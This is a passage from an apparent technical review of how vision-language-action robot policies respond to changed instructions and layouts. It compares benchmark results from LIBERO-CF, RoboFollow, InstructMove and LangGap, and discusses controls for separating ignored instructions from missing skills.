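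Luo and colleagues reduced the wrong-drawer problem by re-rendering each attempt with every object the task didn't mention returned to its original position, so that moving the wrong drawer added nothing to the score. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. The method needs a simulator that can redraw the scene, and in a simulator a tester could usually write a predicate instead. It is therefore more useful for training policies than for judging videos of real robots.

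Before using a judge with swapped instructions, a tester should measure its error rate on videos of robots competently doing the wrong task. These can be the most common failures in such a test. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, completed the training task in 78.6% of LIBERO-CF episodes. A judge with Robometer's 89% error rate would accept about 83 of the 93 soup deliveries that the invented policy A made when asked for milk or ketchup. Policy A would then appear to follow its instructions most of the time, even though its faithful rate is 2%.

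## Giving the instruction of another task in the same scene

The most informative of the three changes is to ask for the milk in a scene where the policy learned to deliver the soup. The instruction is well formed and the robot can carry it out, but it requires a different movement from the learned one. If the robot still delivers the soup, the policy is responding to the scene instead of the text, which it would follow by going for the milk.

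Published results of this test seem to conflict. In one study, every policy switched to the new task in at least three quarters of episodes. In two others, most policies hardly ever switched. The main difference between the studies is whether fine-tuning had included the new instruction in the same scene.

Fang and colleagues write $L_o$ for the set of tasks feasible in a scene $o$ and divide it into $L_o^{\text{in}}$, the tasks with enough demonstrations in that scene, and $L_o^{\text{out}}$, the rest. A tester can take the new instruction from either group. In LIBERO's Goal suite, all ten instructions belong to $L_o^{\text{in}}$, so any swap among them produces another trained pair of scene and instruction. In the soup scene, only the request for soup belongs to $L_o^{\text{in}}$, so a request for milk produces an untrained pair.

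### Switching between tasks trained in the same scene

Ide and colleagues tested trained pairs on the Goal suite. They gave each task the instruction of the next one on the list, and the last task the instruction of the first. Each policy ran 500 episodes.

| Policy | Normal instruction: task completed | Swapped instruction: named task completed | Swapped instruction: original task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
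| π0 | 81.2% | 75.8% | 0.0% |
| π0.5 | 87.4% | 86.4% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA | 77.6% | 82.8% | 0.0% |
| SmolVLA-LP | 87.2% | 86.0% | 0.0% |
| VLA-JEPA | 96.8% | 97.4% | 0.0% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.6% | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| EVO-1 | 89.0% | 89.6% | 0.0% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 98.8% | 0.0% |

The first two columns of results are comparable because the swap uses each of the ten instructions once, so both columns average over the same ten tasks. Six of the eight policies did about equally well in both. π0 lost 5.4 points and SmolVLA gained 5.2, differences only slightly larger than chance would usually produce in 500 episodes. No policy completed the original task in 500 episodes, which is compatible with a true success rate of at most about 0.6%.

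This result is clear, but it adds less to the normal Goal score than it might seem to. All ten tasks share a scene, so an episode of one task with the instruction of another differs from a normal episode of the second task only in its saved starting state. The swap therefore rules out that policies recognise the task from small differences between starting states, but it doesn't show that they understand the words. The probe that Jiang and colleagues trained on task numbers would presumably also pass if given the other task's number.

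### Asking for a task never trained in the scene

Fei and colleagues tested policies in LIBERO's Object suite on pairs of scene and instruction that were not in the training data. They replaced the grocery in the instruction with another one from the same scene and changed the success predicate to match. Success rates fell almost to zero, and OpenVLA-OFT's fell the most.

In all five illustrated failures, the robot carried out the scene's training task. For example, it fetched the soup when asked for butter in the soup scene, and the butter when asked for tomato sauce in the butter scene.

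The new targets, butter, milk and salad dressing, are all targets of other tasks in the same suite, so the policies were trained on demonstrations of fetching them, though not in these scenes. Fei and colleagues nevertheless describe them as out-of-distribution objects, meaning objects unlike those in training.

Fang and colleagues built a larger benchmark, LIBERO-CF, from LIBERO's scene layouts. It has four suites:

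| Suite | Tasks | What the new instruction requests |
|---|---|---|
| CF-Spatial | 15 | An object that was only part of the background in training |
| CF-Object | 10 | A different object from the training task's |
| CF-Long | 10 | A task of several steps with new targets |
| CF-OOD | 15 | An object that never appeared in fine-tuning |

They ran 50 attempts at each task. Each cell in the next table gives the faithful success rate (how often the policy completed the instructed task), followed by the biased success rate (how often it completed the scene's training task instead). The averages weight each suite equally.

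| Policy | CF-Spatial | CF-Object | CF-Long | CF-OOD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 1.1 / 80.7% | 0.0 / 97.6% | 0.2 / 54.4% | 0.1 / 81.7% | 0.4 / 78.6% |
| π0 | 34.4 / 19.1% | 0.0 / 45.0% | 1.1 / 63.1% | 2.7 / 52.9% | 9.6 / 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 24.4 / 56.9% | 5.8 / 66.8% | 15.8 / 50.4% | 6.9 / 69.6% | 13.2 / 60.9% |
| X-VLA | 3.2 / 58.9% | 0.0 / 50.2% | 47.6 / 9.1% | 4.4 / 38.8% | 13.8 / 39.3% |

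On average, every policy completed the training task far more often than the one in its instruction. In the most extreme case, OpenVLA-OFT on CF-Object completed the training task in 97.6% of episodes when instructed to do a different one, compared with 98.4% on LIBERO's Object suite with the normal instruction.

π0 behaved differently on the same suite. It completed the training task in 45.0% of episodes, compared with 98.8% with normal instructions, so the new request did affect it. Yet it never completed the new task. A tester who recorded only that the training task had become less frequent might have concluded that π0 was following its instructions.

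The grounding rates, which measure how often the robot touches an object whether or not it finishes the task, follow the same pattern. OpenVLA-OFT touched the instructed object in 4.7% of episodes and the training object in 83.6%. The rates were 28.8% and 63.0% for π0, 30.8% and 65.6% for π0.5, and 37.3% and 56.1% for X-VLA.

On CF-Object, the faithful grounding rates were 2.0% for OpenVLA-OFT, 6.0% for π0, 11.4% for π0.5 and 1.4% for X-VLA. A robot picking at random among the six groceries it can fetch in such a scene would touch the right one in about 17% of episodes. All four policies did worse, which clumsiness alone wouldn't explain, so something in the scene must have drawn them to other objects.

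The averages also hide large differences between suites. Nearly all of π0's faithful successes came from CF-Spatial, where it completed the instructed task more often than the training task. X-VLA's came mostly from CF-Long, where it followed the instruction in 47.6% of episodes and did the training task in 9.1%. These exceptions, which Fang and colleagues don't explain, show that a policy can sometimes follow an instruction it has never received in that scene.

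### Why both results can be true

The two studies' results seem to conflict even for the same families of policies. π0.5 completed the named task in 86.4% of swapped Goal episodes and 5.8% of CF-Object episodes. For X-VLA, the figures are 98.8% and 0.0%. The studies used different weights, but that is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

During fine-tuning, the policies had to learn to use the instruction to choose the task in Goal's scene, because ten tasks there begin from the same picture. They didn't learn to do this in the soup scene, because the picture alone was enough to identify the task.

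Fang and colleagues describe this with Bayes' rule. For an action $a$, a scene $o$ and an instruction $l$,

$$P(a\mid o,l)\propto P(a\mid o)\,P(l\mid a,o)$$

The first factor is how likely the action is given only the image. The second is how well the instruction fits that action. Dividing the expression for fetching milk by the one for fetching soup gives

$$\frac{P(\text{milk}\mid o,l)}{P(\text{soup}\mid o,l)}=\frac{P(\text{milk}\mid o)}{P(\text{soup}\mid o)}\times\frac{P(l\mid \text{milk},o)}{P(l\mid \text{soup},o)}$$

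If a policy had seen equal numbers of milk and soup demonstrations in a scene, the first ratio on the right would be 1, and any preference for milk in the text would make milk more likely than soup. If the image alone made soup 99 times as likely as milk, the text would have to favour milk by a factor of more than 99 to do the same. When all the demonstrations in that scene showed soup, training did little to teach the policy such a strong response to the text.

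The equation describes how the two influences combine, but OpenVLA-OFT predicts its movements directly and doesn't calculate these two factors.

The LIBERO-Plus results for reworded instructions fit the same explanation, because rewording does the most harm where a policy has to use the text to identify the task. With reworded instructions, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of the benchmark's Object tasks but only 53.2% of its Goal tasks. π0 scored 70.0% and 39.3%. Of the ten existing policies that Fei and colleagues list by suite, all except the original OpenVLA did worse on Goal.

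A few demonstrations of the missing pairs can raise the success rate. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 for a real arm with 20 demonstrations of one main task in each scene, and varied the number of demonstrations for four other tasks. The robot succeeded in 3 of 40 trials on those four tasks with no demonstrations of them, 8 with one demonstration of each, and 22 with two.

The extra demonstrations taught movements as well as pairings, so this improvement doesn't come from language alone. Two of the four tasks, picking up the left or right of three identical cups, needed nearly the same grasp as the main task of picking up the middle one. Success on these two rose from 0 to 4 to 6 out of 20, a smaller gain than on the tasks with new destinations.

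### Reversing a stacking instruction

A stacking task in SimplerEnv falls between the two versions of the test. The official instruction is to stack a green block on a yellow one, and Jiang and colleagues reversed the order. BridgeData V2, the usual training data for this simulator, has 41 demonstrations of the official order and 30 of the reverse, so it doesn't tie such scenes to a single order. However, the simulated scene itself is new to a policy trained on real images.

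The two instructions also contain the same words, so a policy that recognises "green", "yellow" and "stack" but ignores their order can't tell the instructions apart. This pair therefore tests whether a policy uses word order, which LIBERO's Goal suite doesn't test.

Jiang and colleagues ran four policies for 288 episodes with each instruction:

| Policy | Official order | Reversed order | Drop in points (95% interval) |
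|---|---|---|---|
| CogACT-Base | 20.8% | 9.7% | 11.1 (5.3 to 17.0) |
| InternVLA-M1 | 25.3% | 16.0% | 9.4 (2.8 to 15.9) |
| X-VLA | 59.7% | 53.1% | 6.6 (−1.5 to 14.6) |
| Dexbotic | 44.8% | 47.6% | −2.8 (−10.8 to 5.3) |

The two weaker policies lost the most, with CogACT-Base losing more than half of its successes and InternVLA-M1 more than a third. The changes for the other two could be due to chance. The difference between weak and strong policies is less certain than it looks in the table, because X-VLA's interval overlaps considerably with those of the two weaker policies. The intervals are also probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if all 288 episodes were independent. The official test has only 24 starting states, which Jiang and colleagues ran 12 times each.

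The meaning of the scores depends on which stacking order counted as a success. Jiang and colleagues write that they kept the success check fixed when they changed the instruction. But they also treat a high score after the reversal as a good result, which makes sense only if the check was changed to match the new instruction. If the check still required green on yellow, X-VLA's 53.1% would be the rate at which the robot did the opposite of what it was told, and the weaker policies' scores might have dropped partly because they followed the new instruction.

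If the check did test for the requested order, X-VLA's scores are evidence that it uses word order. A policy that behaved the same way under both instructions could produce only one order per episode, so its two success rates could add up to at most 100%, but X-VLA's add up to 112.8%. Dexbotic's add up to 92.4%, so its nearly equal scores don't rule out a policy that stacks the blocks in either order at random. Recording success for both orders in every episode would settle these questions.

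### Removing the training object

Fang and colleagues removed the training object from the CF-Spatial scenes and repeated the same instructions to find out how much of the failure comes from attraction to that object. They call the altered suite CF-Focused.

| Policy | Touches the instructed object: before → after removal | Completes the instructed task: before → after removal |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 6.8% → 31.9% | 1.1% → 14.4% |
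| π0 | 70.9% → 92.7% | 34.4% → 51.1% |
| π0.5 | 39.3% → 68.5% | 24.4% → 54.4% |
| Average | 39.0% → 64.4% | 20.0% → 40.0% |

Average success doubled without further training, so the policies could evidently carry out many of the requested tasks but did something else while the training object was there. The grasp positions of π0.5 in CF-Spatial scenes are consistent with this. The robot's grasps clustered tightly around the training object when it was given the training instruction, but were spread between that object and the requested one when the instruction was new.

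Attraction to the training object can't be the whole explanation, since 60% of episodes still failed without it in the scene. In 24.4% of episodes, the robot touched the requested object but didn't complete the task, and in 35.6% it never touched it. Some policies may go to the place where the training object used to be. Zhou and colleagues saw this when they removed the salad dressing and the robot closed its gripper on nothing. Fei and colleagues also found that success fell sharply when they moved the target objects, and concluded that policies memorise positions.

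The improvement may also overstate how well the policies follow language. With one fewer object in the scene, a robot that picks at random is more likely to pick the right one. LIBERO's Spatial scenes contain two identical bowls, so if the new instruction asks for the second bowl, removing the first leaves only one. A policy that grasps any bowl would then seem to follow the instruction. Running the altered scenes with an empty instruction would show how often the robot goes for the requested object without being told to.

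### Could the policies lack the skill?

Failure on an untrained pair doesn't prove that a policy ignored its instruction. It may have responded to the request for milk but never learned to pick up a carton from that position. On this view, the policy succeeds on the trained pairs in Goal because it has practised those movements.

There is good evidence that missing skill matters. Ide and colleagues moved the target objects in LIBERO's Object suite by 4 to 12 cm and kept the instructions the same. When X-VLA executed ten actions per camera image, its success fell from 97.8% to 22.1% on placements that another policy could handle. Its failure to fetch a different grocery on CF-Object might therefore be partly due to trouble grasping any object in an unfamiliar position.

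Fang and colleagues found a similar problem on their real arm. In a scene where π0.5 had 20 demonstrations of picking up a roll of tape and one of picking up a Pringles can, they told the robot to pick up the can. It reached for the can in eight of ten trials but picked it up in only two, so it mostly followed the instruction but usually failed at the grasp.

But lack of skill doesn't explain why a robot goes to the wrong object. The next table divides the LIBERO-CF episodes into three groups, based on the benchmark's averages. This division assumes that a robot can't complete a task without touching the instructed object.

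| Policy | Completes the instructed task | Touches the instructed object but doesn't complete the task | Never touches the instructed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 4.3% | 95.3% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 19.2% | 71.2% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 17.6% | 69.2% |
| X-VLA | 13.8% | 23.5% | 62.7% |

Poor handling after contact can explain only the failures in the middle column, which make up 27% of the total for X-VLA, about a fifth for π0 and π0.5, and 4% for OpenVLA-OFT. Most failures happen earlier. Some of those may happen because the policy can't reach a new position, but a policy that recognised the target should at least move toward it. OpenVLA-OFT instead completed the training task in 78.6% of episodes.

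A low biased rate is weaker evidence than a high one. π0 completed neither the instructed task nor the training task in at least 45.4% of episodes, and the two rates don't show why it failed in those. A lack of skill could explain a larger share of its failures than of OpenVLA-OFT's.

Removing the training object also counts against the objection, because it doesn't give the policy any new skill. π0.5 completed 24.4% of the CF-Spatial tasks in the original scenes and 54.4% after the object was removed, so inability can't explain all of its original failures. Fang and colleagues also raised π0.5's average success on LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 21.7% with counterfactual action guidance, which strengthens the instruction's effect without new demonstrations.

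Unfamiliar positions seem unlikely to explain most of π0.5's failures on CF-Object. π0.5 still succeeded in 89.5% of episodes when Ide and colleagues moved the target in the displacement test, but in only 5.8% when Fang and colleagues asked for a different object on CF-Object. The comparison is inexact because the two studies used different weights and the other groceries may stand more than 12 cm from the usual target.

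The evidence strongly suggests that the instruction does not determine which object OpenVLA-OFT goes for in these scenes. The low success rates of π0, π0.5 and X-VLA come from both wrong choices and poor execution, in proportions that differ between suites. The two problems can occur together, since a policy that has only ever produced one movement in a scene may not have learned to use the text there or to perform any other movement reliably.

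### Controls for a swap test

A tester can separate the two explanations better by adding four controls:

1. **A reference policy.** Find a policy that can do the requested task in the same scene, for example by fine-tuning a copy of the tested policy on demonstrations of it. For their displaced objects, Ide and colleagues used VLA-JEPA as the reference and kept the 27 of 50 placements where it succeeded at least 75% of the time. They also repeated the selection with other policies as the reference, so that the result didn't depend on one policy's strengths.
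2. **Movements already demonstrated elsewhere.** Choose a target that the policy has learned to grasp in another scene, and a destination it has learned to use. Objects of the same shape are best. Coke, Sprite and Fanta cans, for example, need the same grasp.
3. **The requested position in a familiar scene.** Before asking for the milk in the soup scene, move the milk in its own training scene to the position it will have in the test. If the policy can fetch it there but delivers soup in the soup scene, neither the grasp nor the position is the main problem.
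4. **The same scene without the training object.** Run it with both the new instruction and an empty one. The difference between the two shows how much the text contributes once the main distraction is gone.

The reference policy's success shows that the task is possible with the available cameras and robot, but not that the tested policy has the skill, so the second and third controls are also necessary. A scripted controller with access to the simulator's exact object positions is an even weaker reference, because it can succeed when the camera images don't contain enough information for the task.

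Testers should also report trained and untrained pairs separately. On a benchmark with equal numbers of Goal swaps and CF-Object tasks, X-VLA would score about 49%, even though it scores 98.8% on the Goal swaps and 0.0% on the CF-Object tasks. Measuring how far training on many tasks per scene helps with untrained pairs requires scenes or combinations of words that the policy has not seen.

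## Testing new layouts and new combinations of words

The swap tests show that a policy uses its instructions in a scene where it learned several tasks, but they don't show what it learned about the words. It may have learned what "bowl", "left" and "red" mean, or only which sentence goes with which movement, like the probe that Jiang and colleagues trained on task numbers. Both kinds of policy do equally well while the objects stay in their usual places and the sentences are familiar. To tell them apart, a tester has to move the objects, recombine the words, or both.

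### A sentence as a label

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, describe the two possibilities as idealised policies. A grounded policy works out what the instruction $\ell$ refers to, written $r(\ell)$, finds it in the scene $s$ and acts on what it finds:

$$\pi_{\text{ground}}(a\mid s,\ell)=\pi\big(a\mid g(s,r(\ell))\big)$$

A lookup policy compares the instruction with the training instructions $\ell_1,\ell_2,\dots$ and performs the movement that belonged to the closest one:

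$$\pi_{\text{lookup}}(a\mid s,\ell)=\pi\big(a\mid k(\ell)\big),\qquad k(\ell)=\arg\min_j d\big(f(\ell),f(\ell_j)\big)$$

Here $f$ turns a sentence into a vector and $d$ measures the distance between two vectors. If we swap the positions of the soup and the milk, the grounded policy still fetches the soup, while the lookup policy reaches for the soup's old position and fetches the milk.

Chen and colleagues labelled 381 runs of π0.5 on LIBERO tasks in which they had changed the layout or the instruction. The robot repeated the original task in 52% of the runs and did another task from its training data in 15%. In 27% it completed, or nearly completed, the changed task. In nine runs the researchers both swapped and shifted the objects, and each time the robot followed the shifted object that now occupied the target's old place. This shows that the policy used the camera to locate an object,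 rather than replaying fixed coordinates, but didn't use it to choose which object to go to.

### RoboFollow's four levels

In RoboFollow, whose starting scenes never identify the task, Guo and colleagues test each policy at four levels. An example from the scene about spatial relations, which contains several similar blocks, shows how they differ:

| Level | Layout | The robot must pick up |
|---|---|---|
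| L0 | As trained | The block to the right of the red ball |
| L1 | Red and green balls swapped | The block to the right of the red ball |
| L2 | As trained | The block to the left of the red cylinder |
| L3 | Objects swapped | The block to the right of the green ball |

At L2, the correct block is the same as at L0, and only its description is new. The training instructions contain "left" and "red cylinder", but never in this combination. At L1, the familiar description applies to a different block.

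Guo and colleagues chose the tests so that every required movement also occurs in the training data. Failure at L1 therefore can't be due to a lack of practice at reaching the required spot, a serious possibility in the swap tests on LIBERO.

The other three scenes test attributes such as colour and size, the path and final orientation of an object, and simple logic such as "if" and "not". The next table gives Intent Scores (the credit for choosing correctly) for the first two scenes.

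| Policy | Relations: L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | Attributes: L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.1% | 45.5% | 58.0% | 44.9% | 100.0% | 77.5% | 32.4% | 34.2% |
| ACoT-VLA | 100.0% | 8.7% | 60.9% | 48.0% | 96.4% | 76.3% | 40.0% | 34.0% |
| π0 | 98.2% | 0.0% | 4.1% | 15.7% | 95.6% | 77.5% | 36.3% | 35.2% |
| FastWAM | 83.1% | 0.0% | 13.0% | 41.9% | 82.5% | 32.0% | 24.8% | 18.0% |
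| LingBot-VLA | 80.9% | 0.0% | 24.2% | 46.4% | 77.1% | 7.0% | 32.5% | 6.6% |
| X-VLA | 76.7% | 0.0% | 24.2% | 45.7% | 76.7% | 6.8% | 38.7% | 16.3% |
| Motus | 73.4% | 11.3% | 26.9% | 29.8% | 78.2% | 53.1% | 17.9% | 16.2% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 71.4% | 0.0% | 24.0% | 36.0% | 70.9% | 23.7% | 16.1% | 12.3% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 9.8% | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 28.9% | 23.3% | 10.2% | 18.9% |
| π0.5, empty instruction | 16.0% | 0.5% | 16.6% | 17.4% | 16.6% | 18.5% | 23.1% | 19.3% |

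OpenVLA-OFT never learned the training tasks, so its low scores at the other levels are weak evidence about how it handles language. The other eight policies all score much lower when the layout or the wording changes.

On the relations scene, π0.5's Execution Scores at the four levels are 98.5%, 43.8%, 58.0% and 43.8%, almost the same as its Intent Scores. When it chose the right block, it nearly always completed the task, so its lower scores come from choosing the wrong block.

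π0 learned the same scene just as well, but its score fell to zero once the reference objects moved. A policy that has tied "to the right of the red ball" to one spot on the table would do exactly this. Its zero also helps to interpret π0.5's result. If repeating the trained movement could pass any of the L1 tasks, π0 would have earned some credit for it. π0.5's 45.5% must therefore come from adjusting to the new layout, which a pure lookup policy can't do.

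π0 doesn't memorise positions everywhere, since it keeps 77.5% at L1 on the attributes scene. There the objects differ in colour, shape and size, and the policy can recognise many of them after they move. In the relations scene the candidate blocks look alike, and the policy has to find one object by way of another.

Eight of the nine policies do better on relations at L3 than at L1, even though L3 changes more. Lookup may explain this too. If L3 uses the same swap as L1, the green ball is where the red one was. A policy that treats "to the right of the green ball" as the familiar "to the right of the red ball" and goes to the usual spot will pick up the correct block. So a high L3 score is weaker evidence of understanding than a high L1 score.

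Comparing results with and without an instruction shows how little some words contribute. On the attributes scene at L2, π0.5 scores 32.4% with the instruction and 23.1% without one. Rewording the instruction caused an even larger drop in the scene about paths. At L2, Guo and colleagues replaced "avoid passing over the red slab" with "pass over the green slab", which describes the same route under the benchmark's conventions. π0.5's Completion Rate fell from 81.3% to 0.0%, and no policy exceeded 2.0%. Only the wording differed from training, since the layout and the movement were the same. The test is somewhat harsh because the two phrases mean the same thing only to someone who knows that there are two permitted routes.

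Related experiments also found that policies relied on where objects had been during training. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026), in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, trained SmolVLA to grasp one of five named objects, each of which appeared in three of five regions of a table. When they put the objects in the other two regions, success fell from 44% to 0%. The gripper ended near the named object in 2% of episodes, down from 100%, but still grasped some object in 31%. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) swapped the positions of a named fruit and another object. The fine-tuned policy grasped the right fruit in only 3 of 18 episodes and reached for its old location in the rest.

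Yang, Na and colleagues (2026) report in *Same Scene, Different Task* that fine-tuned policies also struggle with new combinations of whole steps, such as putting a yellow cube on a green plate when the demonstrations showed only yellow cubes on yellow plates and green cubes on green plates.

### InstructMove and new objects

Unlike RoboFollow, InstructMove (Zhao et al.) varies the layout during training, so a policy can't succeed by linking "grasp the mug" to one position.

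In the first three groups of tasks, the robot must pick an object by its kind, attribute or relative position. The fourth group combines picking with placing, and both the object and the destination are ambiguous. The table gives the shares of 100 episodes in which the robot reached and then lifted the right object. A policy that went to one candidate at random would reach the right one in about 17% of episodes in the first group, about 33% in the second and about 50% in the third.

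| Policy | Kind: reach / lift | Attribute: reach / lift | Position: reach / lift | Pick and place: reach / lift / placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 34 / 4% | 44 / 5% | 36 / 2% | 64 / 7 / 3% |
| π0.5 | 82 / 57% | 81 / 62% | 46 / 15% | 88 / 48 / 36% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 76 / 17% | 76 / 7% | 50 / 1% | 60 / 6 / 5% |
| Motus | 41 / 10% | 69 / 17% | 51 / 2% | 57 / 2 / 1% |

π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 found the named object far more often than chance, but GR00T N1.7 seldom managed to lift it. On relative position, none of the four did better than a coin toss, so these results give no sign that the policies understood "left of" or "behind". This agrees with RoboFollow, where relations also gave most policies the most trouble after a change of layout.

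π0.5's results with unfamiliar objects are the best evidence here against the lookup account. When both the target and the surrounding objects belonged to kinds absent from the fine-tuning data, it reached the right object in 81% of episodes and lifted it in 54%, nearly the same as with familiar kinds. No training sentence named these objects, so the policy must have connected the new words with what it saw. GR00T N1.7 reached 67% and Motus 63%, while π0 stayed at 34%.

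Zhao and colleagues also changed only the instruction in 100 scenes containing new examples of familiar kinds of object. Given the original request, π0.5 reached the target in 74% of episodes and lifted it in 48%. When asked for a different object in the same scene, it reached that object in 72% and lifted it in 53%. Policies from the same family rarely switched to the newly named object on LIBERO's Object suite, where they had learned a particular behavior for each familiar scene. InstructMove's test scenes are new, so the policy has no learned behavior for them that could conflict with the request.

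The instruction had much less influence on whether π0.5 acted at all. It lifted something in 66% of episodes when told to pick up an unspecified "object", in 64% when the instruction was empty, and in 66% when asked for something absent. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) found the same difference in two versions of GR00T N1.7. When given the instruction for another trained task in the same scene, they completed that task in 92% and 96% of episodes, but they also started moving in every episode with an impossible, empty or nonsensical instruction.

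### Further evidence that words can help

*MESA* varies its training data even more, with a separate layout and set of surrounding objects for every demonstration. It reports a language-following rate, $L=S/(S+D)$, where $S$ is the share of episodes in which the robot completed the instructed task and $D$ is the share in which it completed another feasible task. For π0.5 the rate was 87.6% on trained tasks and 81.5% on new combinations of trained steps, so when the robot completed a task, it was usually the instructed one. Success was lower, at 62.8% and 46.7%, because many episodes ended without the robot completing any task, and $L$ excludes those episodes.

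The rate dropped to 44.1% on unfamiliar kinds of object, which seems to contradict InstructMove's result. The surrounding objects may explain the difference. MESA includes objects from the training tasks in every scene, so an unfamiliar target appears alongside several familiar ones. In InstructMove's test, every object on the table was of an unfamiliar kind.

*Decoupling Vision, Language, and Action for Efficient Multi-Task Robot Policies* (2026) directly compares labels with words. A policy without language succeeded in 11.3% of episodes, the same policy with a task code in 37.4%, and one with the best text encoder in 55.6%, on phrasings that had not occurred in training. Text was more useful than a label, perhaps because related tasks share words and a policy can apply what it learned on one task to another. Each version was trained only once, but the 18-point gap between text and label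 is large.

### LangGap and training on the missing tasks

Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, kept LIBERO's layouts fixed and wrote 59 new tasks for them, using four kinds of change. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of attempts at the original tasks but only 21.4% at the new ones:

| What changes | Example | New tasks | π0.5's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The ramekin instead of the bowl | 38 | 29.3% |
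| Destination | Onto the stove instead of the plate | 13 | 0.0% |
| Spatial description | The other of two bowls | 5 | 11.0% |
| Action | Open a drawer instead of moving the bowl | 3 | 31.7% |

The 260 failures in the second row are too narrow a basis for Hou and Zhao's conclusion that the model almost completely ignores the destination. π0.5 does well on LIBERO's Goal suite, which includes putting the same bowl on the plate and on the stove. The failures involved destinations that the policy had not practised in the scenes being tested. Hou and Zhao also recorded only whether each attempt succeeded, so it is unclear how often the bowl went to its old destination.

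They then fine-tuned π0.5 on some of the new tasks. After training on a single one, it succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts. The paper's abstract gives the success rate before fine-tuning as 0%, though its results list 3.75%. After training on five new tasks and one original task together, success on the five rose from 0% to 28%. Adding the other 39 original tasks to the training data reduced this to 4%.

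These tests all used tasks from the training data, so they measure how well the policy learned those tasks, not whether it can handle new combinations of words. The 90% result in particular doesn't require understanding, because a policy that does the same thing every time would pass. Hou and Zhao also tested broader generalisation by running two of the policies on all 59 new tasks. The one trained on 45 tasks scored 22.8% and the one trained on 56 scored 20.4%, about the same as before the extra training.

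LangGap argues that there is a fundamental limit on how many instructions robot policies can learn. RoboFollow's results make that unlikely, because π0.5 learned 75 tasks, up to 16 of them in one scene, with Intent Scores between 84.1% and 100.0% at L0. LangGap's policy trained only on 16 new tasks succeeded in 6.2% of attempts on those tasks, down from 26.2% before training. Such a poor result on tasks the policy had trained on suggests a problem with the training recipe or with the demonstrations, which came from a scripted controller.

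### Is short fine-tuning to blame?

A policy might fail these tests because it had too little training, and π0.5's training differed a lot across the three benchmarks. The last column is the number of steps multiplied by the number of examples per step.

| Benchmark | Demonstrations | Layouts in training | Steps | Examples processed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboFollow | 3,750 | Six, with objects shifted by 1–2 cm | 20,000 | 0.64 million |
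| InstructMove | 100 per group of tasks | Varied by program | 5,000 | 1.28 million |
| LangGap, one task | 56 | One LIBERO scene | 20,000 | 0.16 million |
| LangGap, six tasks | 300 | LIBERO scenes | 200,000 | 1.6 million |

The number of training steps is misleading by itself. InstructMove used a quarter of RoboFollow's steps but processed twice as many examples, because each step covered 256 examples instead of 32. In LangGap, going from one task to six raised the number of examples per task from 160,000 to about 267,000, yet success fell from 90% to 28%. A shortage of training can't explain that drop, but it may have contributed to the later drop from 28% to 4%, when the same amount of training was spread over 45 tasks.

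Too little training doesn't explain RoboFollow's results either, since π0.5 scored almost perfectly on the familiar version of two scenes. Guo and colleagues tested this further by varying the training on the attributes scene. Doubling the demonstrations from 25 to 50 per task raised the score at every level but left the gap between L0 and L2 at about 55 points. Extending training from 2,000 to 6,000 steps raised L2 from 31.5% to 37.8%, while L1 fell from 79.2% to 75.7%. Using five phrasings of each instruction instead of one raised L3 from 41.5% to 53.0% but hardly changed L2.

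Fine-tuning may instead do harm by overwriting what the model knew. In *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025), a policy trained on 117 LIBERO tasks got worse at those tasks the longer it was trained on a new one. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) describes a policy that grasped better after fine-tuning but picked up a green cube when asked for a purple one. On MESA, GPT-6.1 Sol, a general-purpose language model without such fine-tuning, moved two robot arms by calling software tools. Its language-following rate on unfamiliar kinds of object was 79.5%, compared with 28.7% for the fine-tuned π0.5. On RoboFollow, though, longer training lowered only the L1 score, and by just 3.5 points, so overwriting probably isn't the main cause there.

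The layouts in the training data explain more. RoboFollow's scenes make the instruction necessary, but object positions hardly vary within a scene, so each sentence always goes with nearly the same movement. A lookup policy can fit such data perfectly. To learn that "to the right of the red ball" depends on where the ball is, a policy needs training examples that pair the same sentence with layouts requiring different movements.

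Chen and colleagues tested this on a real arm with a fixed total of 400 demonstrations. When all of them used one layout, π0.5 succeeded in 3 of 40 trials with objects in new positions. When they were spread over four layouts, it succeeded in 30. But SmolVLA succeeded in only 2% of episodes after Emukpere and colleagues gave it up to 100,000 demonstrations with objects placed at random. It grasped an object, whether the right one or not, in only 12% of episodes, so part of that failure was poor control.

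The policy and its earlier training also matter. π0 and π0.5 learned from the same RoboFollow demonstrations, but only π0.5 adjusted when the reference objects moved. In MESA, π0.5 with 10 demonstrations per task consistently did better than π0 with 100. Guo and colleagues have not yet varied the layouts in RoboFollow's training data. Doing so would show how much of the remaining gap comes from the data, as long as the test layouts stayed out of the training set.

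## Measuring the instruction's effect on actions and inside the model

A success rate is coarse, and estimating it precisely takes hundreds of episodes. It can also stay the same while the robot's movements change. If a new instruction makes the robot approach the soup from another side but still deliver it, the episodes with the old and new instructions both count as successes.

Researchers measure how the instruction changes the predicted movements and how its influence travels through the network. These measurements can show that a policy responds to its instruction and help explain a failure, but they rarely show whether the response is correct.

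### Comparing predicted movements

The simplest measure needs no simulator. A tester gives the policy the same recorded camera image with two different instructions and calculates how far apart the predicted movements are. The tester keeps the robot's state the same and must also reuse the random noise from which policies such as π0.5 generate their movements, because otherwise part of the difference would be due to chance.

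*EndoVLA-OOV* does this for a version of π0.5 that steers a flexible endoscope through a model stomach. Each prediction $\hat{A}$ covers 20 time steps with two motor commands each, so it consists of 40 numbers. The distance between instructions $\ell$ and $\ell'$, averaged over $N$ images, is

$$D(\ell,\ell')=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big\|\hat{A}_n(\ell)-\hat{A}_n(\ell')\big\|$$
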